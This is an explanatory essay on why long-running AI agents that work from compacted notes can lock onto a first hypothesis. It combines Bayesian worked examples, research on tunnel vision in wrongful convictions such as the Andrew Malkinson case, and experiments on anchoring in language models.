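# Keeping long-running AI agents open to revising their leading hypothesis

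## What it means for an agent to be stuck on a hypothesis

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a search or opening a file, then reads the result before choosing again. A program called the scaffold carries out the actions and supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory. People use agents to write and debug software and to do research. Some of these tasks consist of answering a single question over hours or weeks, such as why a system keeps failing.

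An agent investigating a question usually forms a leading hypothesis, the explanation it currently thinks most probable, early in its work. Rival hypotheses are other explanations that could account for the same evidence. An early guess gives the agent somewhere to look first, but it becomes a problem when the agent keeps it despite later evidence against it. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a fault-finding system for heavy-vehicle software that splits the analysis among several agents because a single agent tends to stop at the first explanation that fits. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and drop a good hypothesis at the first finding that seems to contradict it. Judging either failure requires an account of how much a piece of evidence should change an agent's belief, which here means only the probability the agent states or acts on.

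### Why a long-running agent depends on its notes

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is its context window, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop et al., 2026) gives the example of a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history, which fills most of Claude Fable 5's one-million-token window. Models also reason less well as their input grows, so the practical limit is lower than the official one.

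The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the history and the agent continues from the summary. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* also describes agents that write notes to a file and read them back later. The term "working notes" means the written record, whether a summary or a file of notes, that an agent carries from one stretch of work to the next.

The trace, the full log of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations, is often still in storage, but going back to it is slow and expensive. In the example from Tirmazi and colleagues, a fresh 100,000-token summary of the whole session would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes, and the agent would need a new one for every query. Most deployed agents therefore work from the summary they already have, and each compaction shortens text that earlier ones already shortened.

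Compaction removes 90 to 99 per cent of the tokens, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), and Anthropic warns that the lost material can include details whose importance only becomes apparent later. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that nobody can detect the errors in a summary from the summary alone. For example, an agent that resumes an investigation from notes containing the line "order log unreliable, ignore" cannot tell from that line whether anyone checked the log.

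For the revision of beliefs, an agent is long-running if its task involves more text than the model can read at once, so that it depends on notes. An agent that reads server logs all afternoon can meet that condition. Elapsed time matters less, because an agent may spend much of it idle. Kiran Prakash's *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that waits two days for a manager's approval and three weeks for the goods. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that sleep most of the time, wake for a short run and save information about what happened. An agent that exchanges ten short messages over a month might never exceed what the model can read at once.

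### The shop that loses orders

Suppose an online shop asks an agent why it is losing orders. The agent considers three causes: a fault in last week's software release, a failing disk, and a change at the company that handles the shop's payments. For simplicity, assume that exactly one of them is responsible. The agent's priors, the probabilities it assigns before a piece of evidence arrives, are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

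The agent then opens the order log and finds that the losses began before the release. Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. For each hypothesis H, multiply the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of finding the evidence E if H is true. Then divide by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses, so that the results again add up to one:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / sum of all the products

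A disk or a payment partner could have started causing trouble at any time, so we can assign an early start a likelihood of 0.5 under each of those hypotheses. An early start is hard to explain under the release hypothesis, but the log's timestamps could be wrong, so we can assign it 0.1 there. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.06 for the release, 0.15 for the disk and 0.05 for the payment partner. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.26, gives posteriors (the probabilities after the evidence) of about 0.23, 0.58 and 0.19, so the disk is now the leading hypothesis.

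An agent comparing two hypotheses needs only the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one than under the other. Early losses are five times more probable under the disk hypothesis than under the release hypothesis, so they turn odds of 2 to 1 for the release into odds of 5 to 2 for the disk. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, Nickerson (1998) calls an observation diagnostic to the degree that this ratio differs from one. Complaints from customers whose checkout failed would fit the release hypothesis very well, but they would fit the other two just as well, so even a hundred of them should not change the probabilities.

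Suppose the agent then decides that the timestamps are unreliable. An early start is now less surprising under the release hypothesis, so the agent raises the likelihood of an early start under that hypothesis from 0.1 to 0.4. The products become 0.24, 0.15 and 0.05, and the release hypothesis stays ahead.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood, log trusted | Posterior | Likelihood, log doubted | Posterior |
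|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's release | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Failing disk | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Change at the payment partner | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.11 |

The arithmetic is correct both times. The results differ only because of one number, which the agent set when it interpreted the log. An agent can therefore get stuck without breaking Bayes' rule.

### When it is fair to doubt the evidence

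Whether 0.4 was justified depends on what it implies about the clocks. Suppose the release could not produce early losses if the timestamps are accurate, and the log would show an early start half the time if they are faulty, whatever the cause of the losses. Raising the likelihood from 0.1 to 0.4 then means raising the probability that the timestamps are faulty from 0.2 to 0.8, so the agent has gone from thinking the log is probably right to thinking it is probably wrong.

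Even without a check, the agent has reason to suspect the clocks somewhat more, because a reading that conflicts with a plausible hypothesis is some evidence of a bad instrument. If the agent applies Bayes' rule to the clocks too, the probability of a fault rises from 0.2 to about 0.38. But the first calculation already allowed for this, so an agent that uses its new suspicion to justify a higher likelihood counts the same log twice, and even then it falls well short of 0.8.

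Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, treats the general problem. A hypothesis yields predictions only with the help of side assumptions (here, that the clocks are right), and a contrary result refutes only the combination. He takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens a formula for what happens to a main hypothesis h when evidence d does nothing except rule out the combination of h with a side assumption a:

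P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

With a prior of 0.6 for the release and a trust of 0.8 in the clocks, this gives a posterior of 0.23 for the release. Lowering the trust to 0.2 gives 0.55, and both results match the earlier figures. When a strong hypothesis is paired with a weak side assumption, most of the blame falls on the assumption, and Gershman argues that this can be rational.

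His astronomical examples show why the manoeuvre is hard to judge from the outside. Irregularities in the orbit of Uranus seemed to contradict Newton's theory of gravitation. Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and attributed the irregularities to an unseen planet, and within a year astronomers had found Neptune. Le Verrier later explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet he named Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it did not exist, and general relativity eventually accounted for the anomaly.

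Since the same form of reasoning succeeded once and failed once, the agent needs a check that does not depend on its favoured hypothesis. In the shop example, it could compare the order log with the payment partner's record of the same orders. If the times differ by days, a likelihood of 0.4 is reasonable. If the agent never makes this comparison, and would have trusted the same timestamps had they put the first losses after the release, it has set the likelihood to suit its conclusion.

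Small misreadings of this kind add up. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models a reasoner who sometimes mistakes a contrary signal for a supporting one without knowing it, but otherwise applies Bayes' rule correctly. Such a reasoner is overconfident on average. If the misreading is frequent enough, or the individual signals weak enough, the reasoner can end up almost certain of a falsehood however much evidence arrives. This can happen even when it misreads only a quarter of contrary signals. Suppose that, on average, 60 of every 100 signals point to the truth. A reasoner who already favours the false hypothesis correctly counts the other 40 as support and misreads 15 of the 60, so it counts 55 in total. Its confidence in the falsehood then tends to grow as more evidence arrives.

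An agent can make a misreading permanent by recording only its interpretation of ambiguous evidence. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, work through a case in which two reasoners start with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 for a hypothesis A, which is true. Both receive the same eight signals: three clear signals for A, one clear signal against it, three ambiguous ones and a blank. Each reasoner reads an ambiguous signal as supporting whatever it currently thinks likelier, and stores only that reading. After eight signals, the first assigns A a probability of 96/97 and the second 1/7. Had they stored the ambiguous signals as ambiguous and given them no weight, their probabilities would have been 12/13 and 4/7, both favouring A. An agent does the same when it writes "timestamps wrong" in its notes instead of "log and release date conflict,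 cause unknown", which would have kept the question open.

### Lock-in and over-revision

Lock-in means holding a leading hypothesis more firmly than the agent's available evidence warrants, whether or not the hypothesis turns out to be true. An agent that switches to the disk hypothesis at a probability of 0.58 has reasoned well even if an engineer later discovers that the release reached a few servers a week early and caused all the losses. At that probability, the agent should expect to be wrong about four times in ten. An agent that dismissed the log without checking it and kept blaming the release was locked in, even though in this case it was right by luck.

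Keeping the same leading hypothesis doesn't prove lock-in either. If releases had caused nine in ten of the shop's past failures, a prior of 0.9 would have been reasonable, and the early start would have left the release ahead at about 0.64. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains, subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior, meaning roughly that the probabilities fit together and add up to one, while objective Bayesians also want the probabilities spread evenly unless there is a reason to do otherwise. Two agents can therefore read the same log correctly and still disagree, so anyone who accuses an agent of lock-in has to say what prior would have been reasonable.

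Available evidence includes what the agent hasn't read but could reasonably find. An agent that never opens the order log can keep its confidence at 0.6 without miscalculating, but if it could have read the log with one query, it is more confident than the available evidence allows. How much searching to expect of an agent is a matter of judgement and depends on how much effort the search takes.

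Over-revision, the opposite fault, is changing a belief more than the evidence warrants. An agent can over-revise by giving its prior too little weight. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models people who do this with their earlier beliefs. They can overreact to new information, and over time their beliefs may follow the latest signals and never settle. In the shop example, an agent that discarded its priors altogether would, after reading the log, assign a probability of 0.09 to the release and about 0.45 each to the disk and the payment partner. The evidence supports only 0.19 for the payment partner, less than half that figure.

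### Four biases at four steps

Psychologists have several names for ways of getting stuck, and people use them loosely. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that diagnose software faults, uses "anchoring bias" for any premature fixation on one hypothesis that neglects the alternatives. It is more useful to define each bias by the step of the inquiry it distorts, because a remedy for one step may not help with another.

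Anchoring is the pull of a first value or answer on later judgments. The shop's agent settled on 0.6 when it knew little more than that a release had gone out. It would be anchored if it read the log correctly and agreed that the early start counts heavily against the release, but lowered its figure only to 0.5 when Bayes' rule would take it to 0.23. Rabin and Schrag describe a related experiment by Bruner and Potter, in which about 90 people watched blurred pictures come slowly into focus. Everyone saw the same final image, but over half of those who started with a slight blur eventually identified the pictures, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who started with a severe blur and so had poorer cues for their first guesses.

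Nickerson defines confirmation bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways partial to existing beliefs, and stresses that people do this unwittingly, even for hypotheses in which they have no stake. The term therefore does not require a wish to be right, which makes it easier to apply to software. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule. Many guess "successive even numbers" and test the guess only with more even numbers. Every answer is yes, even if the rule is any rising sequence. The shop's agent would do much the same if it examined only orders placed after the release, found plenty of losses among them, and took these as support for its hypothesis, even though all three hypotheses predict losses in that period.

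Escalation of commitment means putting more work into a failing course of action because of the work already put in. Suppose the agent has spent nine hours writing a repair for the release when it reads the log. It correctly revises its probabilities to 0.23 for the release and 0.58 for the disk, but continues the repair because so much of it is done. The error is in its choice of what to do next. Finishing the repair might still make sense if little work remained and the result would be an easy test of the hypothesis, but the nine hours already spent are not a reason to finish.

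Tunnel vision affects the whole inquiry. Innocence Canada's *Tunnel Vision* cites a definition from the Morin Inquiry, a Canadian public inquiry into a wrongful conviction: "a single-minded and overly narrow focus on a particular investigative or prosecutorial theory" that unreasonably colours how investigators evaluate information and act on it. In the shop example, the agent might title its notes "release bug", question only the developers who wrote the release, and plan each day's work as a search for the faulty line of code. When the payment partner writes that it changed its systems two weeks ago, the agent files the message under side effects of the release.

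## How criminal investigations fix on the wrong suspect

Much of what researchers know about tunnel vision comes from wrongful convictions. Criminal cases leave long written records, and a DNA test can show decades later that the police had the wrong person. Researchers can then check the file to see what the investigators knew when they settled on their suspect.

### Three sources of tunnel vision

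In *The Multiple Dimensions of Tunnel Vision in Criminal Cases*, Findley and Scott (2006) start from more than 170 cases in which DNA tests cleared someone after conviction. The immediate faults included mistaken eyewitnesses, false confessions and bad forensic work, but Findley and Scott see tunnel vision in almost every case. They trace it to ordinary cognition, institutional pressure and rules.

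Biases like those described above are part of ordinary thinking and make it hard for people in any setting to stay open-minded. Institutional pressure makes these biases worse. In an adversarial legal system, the roles of police and prosecutors can lead them to pursue one suspect too soon or too zealously.

*A Recipe for Bias* (O'Brien, 2009) reports two experiments that tested one such pressure. Participants reviewed a homicide file and were randomly assigned different standards by which they expected their work to be judged. Expecting to be judged on how persuasively they could argue against a suspect led participants to find the evidence against that suspect more compelling than the other participants did.

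Rules can produce tunnel vision even in someone who has no bias. Findley and Scott argue that the justice system sometimes demands or teaches it as a matter of policy. For example, the Criminal Cases Review Commission investigates possible miscarriages of justice in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It can send a case back to an appeal court, but it normally needs evidence or argument that nobody raised at the trial or on appeal. A case worker who thinks the jury misjudged the evidence it heard can therefore seldom act on that view. The rule allows cases to end, but it also makes wrong verdicts harder to correct.

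### The case of Andrew Malkinson

In the early hours of 19 July 2003, a man strangled a woman unconscious near a road in Greater Manchester and raped her. Holroyde (2023), in *Andrew Malkinson v R*, set out the evidence when the Court of Appeal reconsidered the case. Two police officers remembered Andrew Malkinson's appearance from a traffic stop some weeks before, and they visited him at work the day after the attack. The victim believed she had scratched her attacker's face, but Malkinson had no visible injury to his. She had described a man shorter than Malkinson with a hairless chest, and had mentioned no tattoos, whereas Malkinson had chest hair and tattoos on both arms.

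Police arrested Malkinson on 2 August. The next day the victim picked him out in a video identification procedure and said she was sure. A second witness chose a different man, then told an officer straight afterwards that she had meant Malkinson. A third witness also chose Malkinson, but viewed the images only in January 2004, after reading descriptions of the attacker and seeing a drawing of him in the press. No forensic evidence linked Malkinson to the crime, and the prosecution argued that he had worn a condom to avoid leaving any. A jury convicted him in February 2004, and he received a life sentence.

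The victim's confident identification gave the police some reason to suspect him. The missing DNA was only weak evidence in his favour, since the methods of the time could not produce a clear profile of anyone except the victim. But the case against him also needed side assumptions of the kind Gershman describes, in particular that the victim had recognised her attacker's face correctly but was mistaken about having scratched it.

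The trial judge told the jury that if the victim might have scratched her attacker, the attacker could not be Malkinson. Jurors had a reason to disregard the scratch, because the victim remembered breaking a nail on her left hand but a doctor had recorded the broken nail on her right. Police photographs show the nail on the right hand undamaged, but Malkinson's lawyers never received them. Holroyde concluded that the jury might have reached different verdicts if the lawyers had seen the photographs.

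In 2007 forensic scientists used newer DNA methods to re-examine samples from old cases. BBC News' *Andy Malkinson*, which draws on the case documents, reports that they found an unknown man's saliva on the victim's vest top, close to a serious bite wound. Two searches of the national DNA database found no match. In December 2009 the scientists reported the finding to Greater Manchester Police and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the public prosecutor. A senior CPS lawyer wrote in his notes that if the saliva was the attacker's, "it does not derive from Malkinson". The CPS still advised against further work unless Malkinson won permission for a new appeal. If he did, the lawyer expected to focus on strengthening the case against him.

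Malkinson had by then applied to the CCRC. One of its investigators wrote that there was "no DNA material to speak of" and that more testing would be extremely costly. Another objection in the file was that nobody could be certain the saliva came from the attack. The CCRC rejected his application in 2012 and a second one in 2020.

The CPS later defended its decision. It told BBC News that it had passed the DNA result to Malkinson's lawyers in 2009, and that without a database match no further investigation was possible.

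That reply treats the saliva mainly as a means of finding another suspect, but it was also evidence about Malkinson. If the saliva was the attacker's, Malkinson was innocent, even if nobody could identify the other man. "Someone else did it" was already a rival hypothesis, and a failed database search did not make it less probable.

The doubt about where the saliva came from was more reasonable, because DNA can reach clothing innocently. But someone could have investigated it, for instance by looking for the same man's DNA in the other samples. Later tests found DNA that could have been his in material from under or around the nails of the victim's left hand, which she remembered using to scratch her attacker. It is unclear how much of this a laboratory could have found in 2009. Holroyde noted that the analysis before the court had been impossible at the time of the trial and for many years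 afterwards.

An official review, which the CCRC commissioned from the barrister Chris Henley, was much harsher about the CCRC's handling of the case. The Justice Gap's *CCRC chair to go* reports that Henley concluded the CCRC could have sent the case back as early as 2009. He described "a complete failure" to work out what the DNA might mean. He also found that people throughout the justice system, starting in the Court of Appeal, were reluctant to accept that innocent people are sometimes convicted. Internal documents show that the CCRC was considering rejecting the case for a third time as late as 2022.

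By then Malkinson's new legal team had done much of the work itself. The police had destroyed the victim's clothes, but samples from them survived in a forensic archive, and the team commissioned its own tests in 2019. According to the CCRC's *New DNA breakthrough leads to rape and assault conviction being sent back*, further testing for the CCRC improved on the earlier results and made a new database search possible. The search led to a man whose profile had since been added to the database. The scientist estimated that the results were at least a billion times more likely if the DNA came from the victim, this man and one unknown person than if it came from the victim and two unknown people.

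That figure is a likelihood ratio that only compares hypotheses about whose DNA was on the clothing. Concluding that he was the attacker also depends on where the DNA was, which was beside the bite and in several other samples from the victim. In July 2023 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions. Malkinson had spent about 17 years in custody, longer than he would have if he had stopped saying he was innocent.

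The man was Paul Quinn. A jury found him guilty in April 2026, and in June he was sentenced to 21 years in custody and three further years on licence (AP, 2026). In his sentencing remarks in *R v Paul Quinn*, Bright (2026) said that police attention had "swiftly focussed" on Malkinson, but he gave no opinion on who had made mistakes. He did say that the police would readily have identified Quinn if he had taken less care to avoid leaving evidence at the scene. On that view, a shortage of evidence partly explains the original error.

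The court at Quinn's trial also heard that the victim had told police she was no longer sure about Malkinson after seeing him in court in 2004, and that the police had encouraged her to testify because they were certain. The Court of Appeal had declined to judge the police investigation because that was not its task. In April 2026, Police Professional's *IOPC resumes inquiry into 'one of the worst' miscarriages of justice* (2026) reported that the police watchdog was investigating five former officers and one serving officer, and that a public inquiry was under way. The official findings so far are therefore stronger evidence of lock-in at the CCRC than in the police.

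### Experiments with mock cases

Experimenters can approximate rerunning the Malkinson investigation without its early suspect. They give people the same case file and change only what they ask each person to do with it.

In research separate from her work on prosecutors, O'Brien gave students a mock police file and asked some of them to name a suspect halfway through. She then measured which facts they remembered, how they read ambiguous evidence, and whether they chose to investigate their own suspect or someone else next. Students who had named a suspect early were biased towards confirming that person's guilt as they read on. Asking them why the suspect might be innocent reduced the bias. The students had no careers at stake and no history with the suspect, so committing to a name can be enough to cause this bias.

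Professionals behave similarly. Ask and colleagues (2008) gave police recruits a case with a suspect, then another piece of evidence that either supported or contradicted the suspect's guilt. In one version, a witness had seen the culprit from 10 metres away. Recruits reasoned that a person should be able to see what someone looks like at that distance when the witness incriminated the suspect, but said it was too far for a reliable identification when the witness's account cleared the suspect.

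Some of this scepticism could be rational. If a recruit already has good evidence of guilt, a witness who contradicts it is more likely to be mistaken than one who agrees with it, just as the shop's agent had some reason to suspect its clocks. But the recruits gave the distance as their reason, and how well a witness sees from 10 metres doesn't depend on whom the testimony helps. The researchers also compared DNA, photographs and witnesses, and found that judgments of reliability shifted more easily for some kinds of evidence than for others.

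Charman and colleagues (2017) found that police officers' initial beliefs about a fictional suspect predicted how they evaluated ambiguous evidence, and that these evaluations in turn predicted their final beliefs. Ambiguous evidence should not have changed the officers' beliefs, but it helped to strengthen them.

The bias can be stronger when investigators start out suspecting guilt. Marksteiner and colleagues (2010) led some police trainees to suspect guilt and others to suspect innocence. Trainees who initially suspected guilt rated incriminating evidence as more reliable than evidence that cleared the suspect, while the others showed no such preference. A wish to keep one's beliefs consistent should have affected both groups, so something about suspecting guilt, perhaps the prospect of closing a case, may also have played a part.

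Working conditions also affect how investigators weigh evidence. Ask and Granhag (2007) gave experienced investigators a case that implied a suspect's guilt but left room for another explanation. The investigators rated later evidence of guilt as more credible than evidence against it. Under time pressure, officers held more tightly to their first belief, and the later evidence influenced them less. In a related experiment by Ask and colleagues (2011), police participants processed evidence more superficially when the emphasis was on efficiency than when it was on thoroughness.

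Short written cases leave out most of a real investigation, so Dando and Ormerod (2017) studied the decision logs in which British police record and justify their choices during serious inquiries. Senior officers generated more hypotheses early on than inexperienced investigators did, and they moved between hypotheses both early and late in an inquiry. This suggests that experienced investigators can pursue a case while still considering alternatives. However, a log contains only what its writer chose to record, and officers who consider several theories may be more likely to be promoted in the first place. Experience is also not a reliable protection. Kerstholt and Eikelboom (2007) found that it did not help crime analysts who knew the investigating team's theory before they reviewed its case.

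### Fifty failed investigations

Experiments that demonstrate a bias cannot show how often it contributes to the failure of a real investigation. To address that question, Rossmo and Pollock (2018) studied failed investigations in *Case Deconstruction of Criminal Investigative Failures*. They collected 275 cases and scored each from 0 to 5 on how much information was available and on how widely people agreed that the investigation had failed. They then analysed the 50 cases with the highest average scores. Of these, 43 were wrongful convictions, 45 concerned murders and 42 came from the United States.

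Two researchers, at least one of them an experienced investigator of major crimes, analysed each case. They listed the most important causes of what went wrong and mapped which ones had led to others. In the case of Michael Morton, who was wrongly convicted of murder, a medical examiner misjudged the time of death, which made the timeline wrong. Under pressure from a frightened community and an intrusive prosecutor's office, inexperienced investigators decided early that Morton was guilty. They then read innocent events as signs of guilt and failed to follow important leads.

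Rossmo and Pollock found confirmation bias in 37 of the 50 cases, more than any other cause, and judged it a direct cause of the failure in 22 of them. They describe a common sequence in which a shocking crime attracts publicity, investigators rush to judgment, tunnel vision and confirmation bias follow, and the evidence itself ends up flawed.

Rossmo and Pollock also counted which causes appeared together. Confirmation bias was so common that it would often appear alongside any other frequent cause by chance, so these counts need a baseline. If each cause's count is the number of cases in which it appeared, and the causes were unrelated, confirmation bias should appear in about 74 per cent of the cases with any other cause. The last column below applies that percentage to their figures.

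| Other cause | Cases with this cause | Of these, cases with confirmation bias | Number expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel vision | 24 | 20 | 17.8 |
| High-profile crime or media attention | 23 | 17 | 17.0 |
| Poor management or supervision | 22 | 13 | 16.3 |
| Careless or incompetent investigation | 20 | 12 | 14.8 |
| Improper interrogation | 20 | 18 | 14.8 |
| Rush to judgment | 19 | 17 | 14.1 |
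| Flawed forensics | 15 | 13 | 11.1 |

Confirmation bias occurred alongside improper interrogation in about three more cases than expected by chance, and alongside a rush to judgment in about three more. It occurred alongside publicity no more often than expected, and alongside careless investigation slightly less often. With so few cases, these differences could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that confirmation bias is mainly a fault of careless investigators.

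A larger limitation is that Rossmo and Pollock examined only failures, so their study doesn't show how often the same biases occur in investigations that catch the right person. If detectives also show confirmation bias in 37 of every 50 murders they solve, then finding it in a case file doesn't help determine whether the suspect is guilty. The researchers also knew that each investigation had failed, and an investigator's persistence probably looks more like bias to someone who knows it was misplaced.

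### When focusing on one suspect is reasonable

Some small studies have compared successful and unsuccessful inquiries. Wastell and colleagues (2012) had students investigate a virtual crime scene with several suspects, one of whom was guilty. All the students, including those who chose correctly, looked for more information that fitted their chosen suspect, so that alone does not indicate a bad investigation. Students who settled on a suspect early did worse than the others, and those who ended up wrong spent longer in a virtual workspace after opening confirming evidence.

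First impressions do not always have the most influence. In a mock investigation by Price and Dahl (2014), late evidence affected students' decisions more than early evidence under some circumstances. Police officers in Wallace (2015) behaved more as the usual account predicts, and their belief in guilt was lower when they saw the evidence in the suspect's favour first. An investigator can give too much weight to early evidence or revise too much in response to the latest item, and changing the order of the same evidence can reveal either fault. In Fahsing and Ask (2016), police recruits who read that officers had made an arrest produced about as many hypotheses as recruits who did not, though one might expect an arrest to narrow their thinking. However, the arrest was only one sentence in a longer file.

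Police also have good reasons to concentrate on one suspect. Their time is limited, and the most obvious suspect is often guilty. O'Brien acknowledges in *A Recipe for Bias* that mental shortcuts often work well with little effort, and that whether a shortcut counts as an error depends on the person's goal.

The shop that loses orders shows how much a short cut can save. Suppose the agent can check each of its three explanations in an hour and every check gives a conclusive answer. If it starts with the most probable explanation, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it needs on average:

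0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 hours

The opposite order takes 2.5 hours, so working on the leading hypothesis first is more efficient, even for an unbiased agent.

Investigating one suspect at a time saves effort only if each check could clear the suspect as well as incriminate them. A detective who asks only questions that a guilty person and an innocent one would answer in the same way will never move on to the second suspect. In the Malkinson case, this approach might be defensible until he turned up at work without a scratch on his face, or perhaps until the identification parade seemed to settle the matter. It is much harder to defend after December 2009, when the agencies had a result that could have cleared him and chose not to pursue it.

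Claims that a short cut is usually right also need an independent measure of success. The CCRC has sent about 3 per cent of applications to the appeal courts since 1997, so a case worker who expects the next application to fail will nearly always see that expectation confirmed. But the CCRC itself decides which applications fail, so the confirmation is not independent. Its rejection of Malkinson's application in 2012 looked like another correct prediction until his lawyers proved otherwise.

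### What carries over to an AI agent

An AI agent that picks its own next query can also search selectively, because it faces the same choice as O'Brien's students did when they decided whom to investigate next. If it pursues only its leading hypothesis, its results will be one-sided even if it interprets each one fairly.

A record written around one theory can also mislead any investigator who relies on it. The line "no DNA material to speak of" made a disputed finding look like no finding at all, and a colleague who read only that line would have had no reason to ask about the saliva. A long-running agent that resumes work from its notes can be misled in the same way.

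This part of Findley and Scott's account also applies to agents, because rules affect whoever follows them. If an agent's scaffold has a rule to reopen a settled question only when new evidence arrives, the agent will keep a conclusion it drew badly from the old evidence, much as the CCRC's test can preserve a jury's mistake.

We would need separate evidence to conclude that career pressure, fatigue and pride affect AI agents as they affect detectives. An agent has no career to protect, and the experiments on police officers give no reason to think that a language model tires after nine hours or minds being wrong. Other pressures might have similar effects on agents. Training that rewards convincing answers might act like O'Brien's instruction to build a persuasive case, and a nearly exhausted token budget might act like a deadline. Experiments on detectives and students can't show whether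 they do, so this would have to be tested on language models.

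## How an AI agent's first guess hardens over a long run

Researchers have begun to run such tests on language models, and the results apply to different stages of a long investigation. Suppose the shop's agent works on the lost orders for a week. In the first hour it learns about the release and writes "probable cause: release", with a probability of 0.6. That answer stays in the text the model reads before every action, and the agent chooses its searches with the release in mind. When the context window fills up, the agent writes a summary that keeps the conclusion but may omit the doubts about it. A later session starts from the summary and may treat its contents as established.

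Experimenters have measured how seeing an earlier answer affects a model, and how often agents in failed runs had followed something in a summary. There is less evidence about how agents search. The claim that summaries lose doubts and rival hypotheses is mostly inferred from what developers ask the summaries to contain.

### The earlier answer stays in view

The simplest experiments test for anchoring by showing a model a number before asking it for an estimate. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) used 100 questions. For 60 of them, the model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than a given value, such as 2,500 for the number of fjords in Norway, and then gave its own estimate. For the other 40, the model saw an irrelevant number before the question, such as the number on which a slot machine had stopped.

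They asked each higher-or-lower question many times with a high value and many times with a low one, and measured the strength of the anchor like this, ignoring the sign:

anchor index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the index exceeded 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant, and they used a similar test for the slot-machine questions. Across the 11 models, the share of questions that counted as anchored ranged from 22 to 61 per cent.

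Two models that reason at length before answering had the lowest anchoring rates, 22 and 25 per cent, but the rate for GPT-4o, which does not, was only slightly higher at 27 per cent. The type of anchor made a larger difference. Qwen3-235B, which had the lowest overall rate, anchored on 33 per cent of the higher-or-lower questions and only 5 per cent of the slot-machine ones. A value that appears in a question can be a reasonable hint about the answer, so some of the movement towards it may not be bias.

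A model's confidence also affects how easily an anchor sways it. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, describe earlier work by two of them in which confident models could resist an anchor even when they were wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when their answers were accurate. If agents behave the same way, an outside suggestion will influence the shop's agent most at the start, when it knows least. A remark in the first message that "it's probably the release" could then influence the agent more than the same remark on the third day.

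In these experiments the anchor came from someone else, but Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested the effect of a model's own answer. They asked a model which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then gave it advice from an invented second model, stated that model's supposed accuracy, and let the first model change its answer. In some trials the model could still see its first answer, and in others the researchers had replaced it with "xx". This hid the answer completely, because a language model has no memory of anything missing from its text. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from its internal scores rather than asking for it.

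Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google. It changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of trials when its first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1 per cent when that answer was visible. When the advice contradicted its first answer, the rates were 85.0 per cent with the answer hidden and 39.2 per cent with it visible. In trials where the adviser's answer was blanked out, so that the model received no new information, it never changed a visible answer, and its confidence was too high by 0.21 on average.

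In a separate test with very easy questions, the researchers replaced Gemma's correct answer with a wrong one, and the model corrected the error in about three quarters of trials, so it was not simply copying the answer it saw. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model, Gemma changed it 33.2 per cent of the time, about as often as it changed a hidden answer (31.3 per cent). Ordinary anchoring should have had some effect whoever wrote the answer, so Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model favours answers it takes to be its own.

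The same model also gave criticism too much weight. Suppose it is 80 per cent confident, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. Bayes' rule gives:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The model should therefore become less confident but keep its answer. But when Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence by an average of 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule required. A fall of that size would take its confidence from 0.8 to about 0.37, and the model would switch answers. Even when the adviser was no more accurate than a coin toss, the model switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. Supporting advice changed its confidence by roughly as much as Bayes' rule required.

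The same model can therefore be prone to both lock-in and over-revision, depending on what is in its context. When its own answer was visible and the advice contradicted it, the two errors largely cancelled out, and its final confidence was only 0.09 too high on average. That balance was fortunate, and a different scaffold could easily upset it. For example, an agent might hold on to its hypothesis while working alone and then abandon it as soon as a user expresses doubt.

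Gemma's first answer also gave it no information that it could not work out again from the question. But if a long-running agent's earlier conclusion rests on nine hours of work that the agent can no longer read, the agent should give that conclusion some weight as evidence. How much weight depends on how carefully it did the work, which the agent cannot judge from the conclusion alone.

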